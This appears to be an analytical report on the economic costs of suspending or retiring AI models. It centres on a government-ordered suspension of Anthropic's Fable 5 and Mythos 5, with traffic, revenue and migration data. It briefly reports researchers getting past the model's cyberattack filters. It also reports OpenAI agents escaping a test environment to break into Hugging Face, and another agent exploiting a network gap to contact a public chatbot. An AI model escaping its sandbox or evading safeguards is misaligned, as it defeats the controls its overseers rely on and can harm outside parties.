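Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked requests related to cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

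Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

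The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Total Recall*, a commentary by the technology advisory firm Forrester, argues that a developer able to check citizenship could have kept serving Americans, although making sure that resellers and customers did the same would have been far harder.

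Anthropic objected that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the suspension removed little danger, which affects whether it was worth the cost but not how large the cost was.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry followed soon after.

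Other accounts give different dates or lengths for the suspension. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days. *Quantitative Analysis*, an article on the suspension's effect on the market, gives 18 days but dates the return of access to 3 July. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) corrected a report that the models had returned by 18 or 19 June. By Anthropic's dates, the suspension lasted a little over 18 days.

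### What stopped and what kept running

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded when the shutdown happened by sending Fable a one-word message about once a minute. He could still use the model at 9:01 pm Eastern time, after Anthropic's announcement. His first failed request came at 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the order arrived, and returned an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. He had about an hour's warning, which a customer who had already left work for the weekend did not get.

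Open Fable sessions returned errors, while new sessions ran on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the company's other models were unaffected. A program with Fable's name written into its code would have failed until somebody changed the name, but its database and logins would have kept working. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in one evening without causing a cloud outage.

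How well Opus 4.8 replaced Fable depended on the work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks, Fable scored 80.3% and Opus 69.2%, according to the software company ASSIST Software. Opus therefore completed 86% as many tasks as Fable but failed more than one and a half times as many. A programmer with routine work might hardly have noticed the change, but one who had bought Fable for problems Opus couldn't solve would have lost most of what they paid for. Most customers couldn't switch to OpenAI's next models, the GPT-5.6 family, because OpenAI didn't release them widely until July, after a preview that the government required.

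The model was also slightly different when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging and passes them to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable, and after a short period they would have to buy credits to use it at all. A loss estimate that stops at 1 July therefore leaves out what customers lost through these changes.

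### Traffic on OpenRouter and Vercel

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers send requests to hundreds of models through one account. *Quantitative Analysis* added up the tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in the requests sent to each AI developer's models. In the table, Anthropic's token counts for the first and third weeks are its share multiplied by the rounded total.

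| Week in June | All traffic, trillions of tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens, trillions | GLM's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before the release) | 24 | 19.1% | About 4.6 | 0% |
| 9–15 (release and shutdown) | 29 | 20.7% | 5.95 | 0% |
| 16–22 (suspended) | 32 | 17.7% | About 5.7 | 4.7% |
| 23–29 (suspended) | 32 | 17.6% | 5.63 | 6.7% |

From the second week to the fourth, Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points and its traffic by about 5%, while the market grew. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Zhipu, took most of the lost share.

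Measuring from the second week makes the fall look worse, because Fable's launch had pushed up that week's figure, presumably as many people tried it out. Between the week before the launch and the last week of June, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 points, and its traffic rose by over a fifth. If Anthropic had kept its earlier share of 19.1%, it would have handled about 6.1 trillion tokens in the last week of June. The actual figure was about 8% lower.

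The suspension may not have caused even that shortfall, because Zhipu announced a new model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. It ranked second only to Opus 4.8 on three tests of long programming tasks, according to *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*, and it cost a tenth as much as Fable per token. Daily traffic suggests that the release of GLM-5.2 mattered more than the loss of Fable. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable, the older GLM-5.1 handled 50 billion tokens, fewer than its usual 63 billion. Traffic to GLM models rose to 262 billion tokens the next day, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion the day after. Some developers may have been keener to try GLM-5.2 because they had just lost Fable, but the traffic data can't separate them from those who would have tried it anyway.

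(These daily figures also show that the zeros in the table can't be right. GLM-5.1 alone accounted for nearly 2% of traffic in the first week, so GLM gained a little less than the table implies.)

Open-weight models like GLM-5.2, whose developers publish the weights, were already gaining customers before the suspension. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese open-source developers' share of OpenRouter usage rose from about 2% in mid-2025 to over half by June 2026. The shift continued after Fable 5 returned. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026), with figures updated at the end of August, puts open-weight models at 69.1% of the traffic he could attribute to a named model.

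A second marketplace, run by the website hosting company Vercel, provides figures on spending as well as tokens. Vercel (2026) found that Fable reached 22% of Opus 4.8's request volume within four days of its release. Total spending on the marketplace rose by 27% in June despite the suspension. Anthropic received 61% of the money for 32% of the tokens, so token shares, like those from OpenRouter, can be a poor guide to shares of spending.

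The traffic figures are an even poorer guide to work done. *Quantitative Analysis* notes that GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 uses 16,000. A developer who moved a job from one model to the other would change the traffic figures by a factor of more than two and a half while producing the same work.

Neither marketplace's figures cover companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through a large cloud provider. Marketplace customers can also switch unusually easily, because their accounts already include hundreds of models and they may only need to change the model name in their settings. A bank that has spent months approving one supplier would take much longer. The figures therefore probably make switching look easier than it would be for most large organisations.

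### What customers and Anthropic reported

There are few accounts from customers, and most are second-hand. Gooding's *US Government Forces Anthropic to Pull Claude Fable Days After Launch* describes widespread dissatisfaction, especially among people who had paid for Fable and begun using it in complex projects. *Quantitative Analysis* collected comments from developers who tried GLM-5.2 instead. Some had built a chat bot and a coding agent with it over a weekend for $20 and noticed nothing wrong, while others complained that it went round in circles and doubted itself. None of the developers said how much work they had lost.

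During the suspension, businesses in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region could still use every other Claude model and all of Anthropic's competitors. McCann therefore overstates what happened when he writes that they were locked out of their AI infrastructure for the whole period with no recourse. His article also quotes the founder of a small company, who advises customers to plan for a second model in their contracts. This is sensible advice for future suspensions, but it doesn't show that this one did much damage.

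Forrester judged that the suspension was unlikely to have substantially affected companies, because most had not yet built Fable into their products. Many had only been testing it. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Following US Government Order*, Microsoft had restricted access to Fable even before the order. Forrester made its judgement during the suspension, based on reasoning about adoption rather than a survey of losses. The reasoning is still strong, because three days is barely enough time for a large company to approve a new model, let alone reorganise its work around one.

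Mythos 5 may be an exception. Its users were looking for vulnerabilities in their own systems to fix before attackers found them, and Anthropic says it does this better than any other model. The approved US organisations went without it for two weeks, and partners elsewhere for longer. If attackers broke into one of them through a flaw that Mythos would have found, the damage would be a cost of the suspension that no count of tokens would include. Nobody has reported such a case.

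Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit" in June, largely because of the restriction on Fable, and then rebounded, according to the Financial Times report *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). Annualised revenue, meaning a month's revenue scaled up to a year, rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the quarter that contained most of the suspension. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order* cited a projection of about $10.9 billion for that quarter when the suspension began.

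Anthropic's revenue beat the projection, which suggests that the suspension cost it little compared with its growth, though revenue might have been higher still with Fable on sale. A small loss would be expected because, as the forecasting company FutureSearch pointed out at the time, Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, was running on models the order didn't cover.

Revenue can also change for reasons unrelated to customers' losses. According to a report on MEXC, Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, predicted that the dispute would probably help Anthropic because buyers often take a regulator's attention as proof that a model is powerful. If he was right, Anthropic could have gained from a suspension that left its customers worse off.

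### The spending at stake in a repeat

The Fable case provides little evidence about the cost of withdrawing a model that companies have used for a year. By then their engineers would have adjusted instructions to suit it, staff would have learned what to trust it with, and other software suppliers would have built it into their own products. Two parts of the net loss, the value of the dependent work and the one-off cost of switching, would therefore be much higher than they were after three days.

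Anthropic expects that it could happen again, and the prospectus for its share sale lists similar government actions as a risk to the business, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Customers' later spending on Fable gives a rough idea of the sums involved. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* finds that in the month or so after its return, Fable accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. In August Hammond reported that the share of spending had levelled off at about 11%.

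At a rate of $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in about $178 million a day, or $3.2 billion in 18 days. If 11% of that is for Fable, another 18-day suspension would put about $350 million of spending at risk.

This figure assumes that Ramp's customers are typical. Ramp warns that its sample leans towards technology companies and that Fable's real share is probably lower. Anthropic also sells subscriptions to individuals, who may use the model more or less than businesses do. A different breakdown of Ramp's data, published by Willison (2026), puts Fable at only 8.0% of spending in July. The models it lists account for 63% of spending, however, and if the rest divides in the same way, Fable's share is nearly 13%. These shares would give about $260 million and $410 million respectively.

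The effect of a suspension depends heavily on which model an authority withdraws. Opus 4.8, the model that most Fable users fell back on, had 28.0% of the spending on the same list, three and a half times as much as Fable. Suspending it for 18 days would affect about $900 million of spending, and many of its customers had been using it for longer and for more of their work than Fable's customers had used Fable.

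None of these sums is an estimate of loss, because customers who can't buy Fable keep their money or spend it on something else. Suppose a company pays $100 for work by Fable that is worth $150 to it, a gain of $50. When Fable is suspended, the company pays $50 for work by Opus that is worth $90, a gain of $40. Its spending on Fable has fallen by $100, but it is only $10 worse off. A company with no usable alternative loses the full $50, and one that misses a contract because the work is late could lose several times what it paid for Fable. With these invented numbers, $350 million of spending would mean a loss of $35 million if every customer were like the first company and $175 million if every one were like the second.

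Anthropic's loss is also smaller than the missing sales, because the first company still pays Anthropic $50 for Opus. If that company had moved to OpenAI, OpenAI would have gained part of what Anthropic lost.

The $350 million also can't be compared with Parametrix's estimate of $500–650 million for the AWS outage, because that estimate covers what companies lost rather than what they would normally have paid.

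### Scheduled retirements

Developers also routinely withdraw models when newer ones replace them. OpenAI, for example, set 14 October 2026 as the date for removing GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, about three months after the general release of the GPT-5.6 models. According to Business Tech Navigator, a site for companies that use AI, these retirements come with months of notice, whereas the June suspension came with none.

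With that much notice, a company can run the old and new models side by side, compare their answers and switch when it is satisfied. The engineers' time still costs money, but the company needn't lose a day's work. If the new model is worse at some task, the company finds out while it can still use the old one. After the June order, a company had to do the same testing while its product was broken or running on a model it hadn't chosen. Notice doesn't help people who want only one particular model, as some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o did.

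The fact that most retirements go smoothly is therefore weak evidence that an emergency withdrawal would cost little. Developers choose to retire old models that they can replace with better ones. An authority worried about a dangerous model is more likely to withdraw the newest and most capable one, and the best available replacement would be worse. A model removed from one product may also remain available elsewhere, such as through the developer's API, the interface that other companies' software uses.

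Some practices from model retirements could still be used when a safety order suspends a model. In June, Anthropic named a replacement in its error message, and its apps automatically moved new sessions to another model. Forrester recommends that companies list every process that depends on one named model and test a fallback before they need it. A company that had done this for a retirement in the spring would already have done most of the work when Fable was suspended without warning.

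## Losses from withdrawing a model that outage figures leave out

Customers who permanently lose a model have to find, install and test a replacement, and some lose something the replacement doesn't provide. Outage estimates that cover only the time until service returns leave out these losses, so the evidence for them comes from diaries, surveys, users' posts and records of software changes.

### Four days without a language model

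Oh and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go four working days without any language model. The participants wrote diary entries when they felt the urge to use one and gave interviews afterwards. Some postponed or abandoned tasks. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided they didn't have to be perfect. An English teacher took longer to find materials and had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime.

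A loss model based on interrupted revenue would leave out most of this, because the emails still went out and the lessons presumably took place. The postponed work would also be a bigger loss in a real withdrawal. Participants knew when they would get their tools back, and one planned to start on her backlog as soon as the study ended. If the tools had never returned, she would have had to do that work another way or drop it.

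Participants also reported some benefits, which reduce the net loss. They understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and two found other people more helpful than a model.

The sample is small and unusual. Six of the ten participants were students, and Oh and colleagues chose people who depended heavily on these tools. The researchers collected 200 diary entries, exactly the minimum they had asked for at five a day, so the total doesn't show how often people needed a model. One participant said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week, which suggests the study missed some of the worst disruption.

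The study also removed access to every model. One participant normally switched from ChatGPT to Grok for another perspective, and most people could switch models too if a developer withdrew only one. The diaries therefore describe something closer to a halt of all language models.

### What people would accept to give up AI

Economists can estimate the value of a free service by asking how much people would have to be paid to go without it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a random amount between $1 and $500. They estimate that the average user would need $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025.

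However, half of users would accept about $11 or less to go without AI for a month. The average is much higher because a minority value the tools highly, and 12% of respondents refused even $500.

Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. This is consumer surplus, the value people get from a service beyond what they pay for it. Collis and Brynjolfsson's first estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion for 2024. The latest, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. Between March and July, the number of users rose but the value per user fell slightly.

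Revenue doesn't include this value to users because three-quarters of those surveyed don't pay for a subscription. Outage models based on companies' revenue leave it out too. When a free chatbot stops working, a person who uses it to understand a letter from the hospital loses that help, but no company's sales fall.

All AI tools together are worth $183 billion a year to American users, or about $500 million a day. That is close to Parametrix's low estimate for the AWS outage, although Parametrix counted companies' losses and the survey measures value to individuals. Over the 18 days of Fable's suspension, the value of all AI tools would come to about $9 billion.

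The suspension must have cost these users much less than that, because they still had every other model. Losing one AI tool can't be worse than losing all of them, so the value of all AI tools is an upper limit on the loss from withdrawing one. If someone values all AI tools at $124.50 a month and would still get $120 of value without their favourite model, withdrawing it costs them $4.50. The survey doesn't measure how much value users would still get without their favourite model, so it can't show how far the true loss is below the limit.

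Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who use several AI tools don't value AI significantly more than people who use one, which they see as a possible hint that the tools are good substitutes. The hint is weak, because elsewhere in the paper they list the number of products used among the factors associated with higher value.

The $183 billion estimate of the limit is also uncertain. It could be too low because the calculation ignores any value above $500 a month and respondents may have forgotten the AI inside search engines and customer service. It could be too high because the survey asked each person to give up AI while everyone else kept it. One participant in the Korean study felt that people who don't use these tools lose out to those who do. That disadvantage would disappear if everyone lost the tools together.

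### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of users objecting to losing a particular model. OpenAI released it in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

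That percentage understates demand, because people on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o. If OpenAI calculated it from the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in mid-2025, it would still mean 700,000 people a day.

Some users still had access to GPT-4o after its retirement. Companies and schools could use it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), and developers could still use it through the API. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own versions. A safety order would probably block these alternatives.

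Many of the protesters had lost a model they were emotionally attached to. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

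Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts under the same hashtag until March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2.3% of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. She takes this as a sign that users doubted a replacement was possible, but people who had found one they liked had little reason to post under #keep4o.

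*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a paper comparing generations of GPT models, suggests that the protest was grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new models were less capable. Grief counts as a loss in a cost estimate even if GPT-5 answers equally well. But nobody appears to have asked GPT-4o's users what they would have paid to keep it, so there is no figure to put into the net-loss formula.

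Studies of outages are unlikely to capture what users lose when a model is withdrawn, because users expect the same model back after an outage. Reddit users reacted to a ChatGPT outage in December 2024 with frustration, anxiety and humour, according to the working paper *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026).

### Retesting and recertifying

Many developers don't switch to another model before the old one shuts down, even when they get notice. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for changes that moved software off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He estimates that developers made 82% of these changes after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after it. Longer notice seems to help. For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the changes were late, compared with about 14% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice.

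People who read a sample of the late changes classed 40% as repairs and most of the rest as planned updates or tidying up, so a late change doesn't always mean that a product was broken for weeks. Kim's data also cover only public code, which includes many hobby projects, and leave out software whose owners never fixed it.

The amount of work depended on how the software used the model. Applications that only sent it prompts needed a median of 6 new lines of code, while those with agents or tools needed 63. Applications built on a fine-tuned model, which the customer has trained further on its own data, needed 693, because the customer has to redo that training on the replacement.

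In about 8% of the genuine cases, the software hid the error from its users. One app for identifying dog breeds, for example, answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A firm that monitors whether services respond, as Parametrix does, could record such an app as working normally.

Companies may get faster at switching models with practice. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio first took a couple of months to adapt its prompts to a new model, then developed a method that cut this to a couple of weeks. Kim found less improvement among 85 projects that had been through more than one retirement. They were late just as often the second time, though they switched sooner after the shutdown.

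Organisations that need official approval for their software face a longer delay. In March 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use, the US Defense Department gave its staff and contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's models. Users had to replace a model just as they would after a withdrawal, although in this case the customer dropped the supplier. The head of a security company, quoted in Air Force Times, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. If that work started on the day of the order, some users would have no approved system for 6 to 12 months. An official said that staff were already using Excel to do by hand some of the work they had done with Claude.

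These estimates come from people who liked Claude or work with the military on such systems, and some of them hoped the department would reverse the order. A source close to the contractor Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping the model is simple, but replacing what people have built around it takes longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, added that staff had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes and might miss those of a new model. No similar account appears to exist for a hospital or a bank.

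### A lasting gap in quality

If the best model never returns, its users may have to accept worse results on their hardest tasks. No published study appears to have measured this loss after a real withdrawal. Fable's users fell back for only 18 days on a model that completed 86% as many difficult programming tasks as Fable.

The most detailed account of a replacement, *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), describes an improvement. The software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers 5.3 million questions a month, mostly for call centre staff. The team rejected models that failed the company's checks on privacy, bias and cost, then compared the rest on about 250 test questions, using human grading to check the automatic scores. Their main choice, Qwen3-32B, answered correctly about 6 to 10 percentage points more often than Haiku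 and cost less, but it could not process files, so Verint needed a second model for that.

Verint was replacing a small, old model with newer ones, so its result is a poor guide to the effect of losing the most capable model. Users of that model would have only weaker ones until another developer caught up, or for as long as the ban lasted if an authority banned every model with the same dangerous ability.

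### Losses to society and transfers between suppliers

A developer loses revenue when it withdraws a model, but society may not lose the same amount. Within hours of the Defense Department's move against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the military's classified networks. Anthropic had a defence contract worth $200 million, and any of that money that moves to OpenAI is a transfer between companies. The hours people spend on recertification and working in Excel are a loss to society, because they could have spent them on something else.

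Suppose a customer pays $20 a month for a model that is worth $30 a month to them and costs the developer $5 a month to run. If the developer withdraws it and nothing can replace it, the customer loses $10 a month and the developer loses $15, so society loses $25. An analyst who added the model's full value to the developer's revenue would overstate the loss as $50. If a competitor offers an equally good model at the same price and running cost, society loses only the cost of switching. Neither case includes the money already spent on training, because withdrawing the model doesn't change it.

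In this example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey measures only the customer's $10, not developers' profits. An estimate of the full social cost would therefore have to add any profit that doesn't move to a competitor.

Routine retirements seem to send little revenue to competitors. In Kim's data, only 8% of the changes that named a new model were to another provider's model, and Anthropic's share of traffic fell only slightly during Fable's suspension. There are no public figures for what OpenAI lost by retiring GPT-4o. Wu found that the most common theme, at 15% of posts, was OpenAI's response to the protests and users' trust in the company, but posts don't show how many people cancelled their subscriptions.

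Lost trust can still impose a cost on society if customers pay for backups they would not otherwise need. In Kim's data, 16% of the changes added a second provider and kept the first. Such backups would also reduce the losses from the next withdrawal.

| Cost | Loss to society or transfer | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed or abandoned work | Loss, except for sales that competitors pick up | Fades as customers install replacements |
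| Rewriting and retesting | Loss | Ends when the replacement works, but returns with the next withdrawal |
| Recertification | Loss | May last more than a year |
| Lower quality on the hardest tasks | Loss | Until an equally good model is available |
| Grief over a particular model | Loss | Unknown |
| Developer's lost sales | Mostly a transfer if customers move to a competitor | As long as those customers stay away |
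| Lost trust in the developer | Loss if customers buy extra backups or give up useful tools, transfer if they only change supplier | May continue after the model returns |

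## Halting more than one model, or a model that cannot be isolated

Someone who loses one AI model can usually switch to another. If an authority halts several at once, more people need a substitute and fewer are left, so the cost can rise faster than the number of models halted. If the authority has to switch off data centres or networks to stop a model, the loss is comparable to the loss from a cloud outage.

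| What stops | What customers can still use | What limits the substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| One model | The developer's other models and competitors' models | Little, since the same chips can run another model |
| One developer's models | Competitors' models | Competitors' spare chips |
| Agents that use tools, at every developer | Chat with the same models, older software, staff | Staff time |
| All frontier inference | Smaller models, staff | Quality more than the number of chips |
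| Shared infrastructure | Whatever works offline or in another region | Nearly everything, including access to records |

### From one model to one developer's models

When a developer withdraws one model, the chips that ran it can run another. So Anthropic could move Fable's users to Opus 4.8 in June without finding more chips, as long as Opus needed no more computing per request. If a regulator suspends the whole company, its chips stand idle while its customers turn to competitors, who have to serve them with their existing chips. A competitor could rent the idle chips, but it would first have to agree terms and trust someone else's data centre with its weights.

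A second product from the same developer is an unreliable backup even in an ordinary outage. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers outages that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had reported up to August 2024. About 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services: the chatbot, the API and a console for trying out models. Only 8% of OpenAI's incidents affected all four of its services, but its API had an outage on about half the days when ChatGPT did.

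These figures are by product, so they don't show how often an older model keeps working when a newer one fails. OpenAI has described one fault that hit many models together. The automated systems that assign chips to models had queued changes during a pause, then made them all at once, which took several groups of chips out of service. Models from GPT-4.1 to the GPT-5 series had errors for about half an hour.

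The US Defense Department's break with Anthropic in March 2026 is the closest real case of a customer choosing to give up all of one developer's models. Park and Shih (2026), writing on an investment firm's blog, treat it as an ordinary supplier risk, in which an organisation that relies on a single outside provider for a critical process has limited control over that process. But the department gave its staff and contractors six months to stop using the models, so they did not all need a replacement at once. If a regulator suspended a developer in an emergency, all of its customers would need a competitor's model in the same week.

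### Spare capacity at the remaining suppliers

Whether those competitors could cope depends on how many more requests they can handle than they normally receive. If m is the share of all requests that a halt displaces, and h is the other providers' spare capacity as a fraction of their normal load, then

share of displaced requests that fit = h × (1 − m) ÷ m

up to a maximum of 100%. The table assumes a spare capacity of 20%, which is an invented figure, and that the suspended developer's chips stand idle.

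| Share of all requests displaced | Room at other providers, as a share of all requests | Displaced requests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | All |
| 20% | 16% | 80% |
| 40% | 12% | 30% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% |

If competitors can handle 20% more traffic than they do now, doubling the halt from 20% to 40% of all requests raises the number they cannot take on sevenfold, from 4% of the total to 28%. Anthropic's models handled 32% of the tokens on Vercel's marketplace in June. If that share were typical of the whole market, competitors could take on only about 43% of Anthropic's traffic.

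This can greatly reduce s, the share of value that people keep by substitution in the net-loss formula. Suppose each company could keep 90% of the value of its AI work by moving to another model, but other providers had room for only 30% of the displaced requests. Together the companies would keep about 27%, plus whatever their staff could do by hand. The true figure would probably be higher, because providers could raise prices or turn away free users, leaving the scarce capacity to those who value it most. They could also run smaller models that need fewer chips, or delay less urgent jobs until the night. However, if providers accept all the displaced requests and their services slow down, their existing customers lose some value too.

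Recent reliability problems suggest that some AI companies have had little spare capacity. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3.7 million problems that US users reported on Downdetector, a website that tracks outages. The analysis counted days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of reports. Four AI services had a combined 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them at Claude. Ookla, which runs the analysis, attributes Claude's problems to its rapid growth.

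User growth also inflates this measure. If Ookla calculated the median over the whole period, a service with many more users in 2026 than in 2025 would pass the threshold more easily without becoming less reliable. Claude averaged 2,830 reports a day in March 2026, three times as many as in February. Some of that increase may reflect new customers.

People look for substitutes within hours. During one ChatGPT outage, searches for Claude nearly doubled and traffic to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek rose by 109%, according to IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam*. There is less evidence that such a rush has brought down a competitor. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that one may help explain a Claude outage in March 2026, when people were leaving ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement with the US military. Those people left by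 choice over several days, whereas a forced halt would move far more users at once.

Users displaced by other outages may also have overloaded ChatGPT on 3 September 2026. Claude and Grok began failing at about 6:30 am Pacific time, and ChatGPT followed just over an hour later, which roughly fits that explanation. But OpenAI blamed a routing error, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence that traffic from Claude had caused ChatGPT's trouble. Overload therefore remains a plausible risk of halting a large developer's models, but the evidence from these cases is too weak to show how large the halt would have to be.

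### OpenAI's halts of tool-using agents

OpenAI has twice halted a class of internal workloads. In July 2026, during a test of a new model, its agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In response, OpenAI paused frontier inference in its research clusters for any workload that could run code or use tools to reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later restored a more restricted way to run code and assessed workloads individually before letting them resume.

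OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

The other halt followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot for help. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The wider pause began on or just after Friday 25 September and had no set end date. Before lifting it, OpenAI required staff to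 confirm that they had closed the gap and then try again to break the system's defences. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) adds that the company expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

It is unclear from the announcement whether the pause affected customers. The July pause applied to research clusters, but the September wording doesn't distinguish between OpenAI's researchers and people who pay for its agents. IANS mentions no interruption to ChatGPT or the API. So many people use these tools that an interruption would have been hard to miss, so the pause probably applied mainly to OpenAI's internal work.

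OpenAI's pauses therefore provide little evidence of what customers would lose if their agents stopped. The only recorded losses were OpenAI's own. It said in August that meeting its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, but it gave no figure. Delaying a future model is also a different kind of loss from interrupting work that customers are already doing.

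In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system added 20% to the inference computing it monitored. If an authority let agents resume only under similar monitoring, providers would need more chips to do the same work. In the example above, monitoring every request with that overhead would use up all the spare capacity.

If an authority halted tool-using agents at every developer, customers could still ask the same models questions. A programmer could copy code from a chat window, as programmers did in 2023, and a clerk could carry out the agent's steps by hand. These substitutes need more people rather than more chips. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 invoices a night, and a clerk with a chatbot can check 100 a day. A company that can spare two clerks can still check 20% of its invoices. If it let its other invoice clerks go when it installed the agent, it can't check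 more until it hires replacements. The cost of halting agents therefore depends heavily on how many companies have reached the later stages of the argument from dependence.

An operator also needs to halt one kind of work without disturbing the rest, which can be difficult. In July 2025, OpenAI changed the code of a system that mainly managed low-priority work but also some inference for customers. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), the faulty change caused errors in one model for about 20 minutes and in ChatGPT's search feature for about 35. An authority that ordered a class halt at short notice could expect some accidents of this kind.

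### All frontier inference

The outages of 3 September came closer than any other recent event to a halt of all frontier inference. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but ChatGPT, Claude and Grok don't usually go down together. Grok was out for about three and a half hours, and Claude had errors for nearly three. OpenAI fixed a routing error after about half an hour, although more errors followed. According to International Business Times, Downdetector received over 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, the most for that service in more than a year.

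Companies that had a second model as a fallback may have found that it was down too. Ticong (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching models helps little when several services fail at once. Reports of problems with Gemini are less certain. CircleID notes that Google had not acknowledged a Gemini incident and that Google's cloud status history showed none for that day.

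During a joint outage of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa told staff and students that it had seen no direct effect on campus users. However, the number of complaints doesn't measure lost work, because someone whose chatbot fails for an hour may just wait instead of contacting a help desk.

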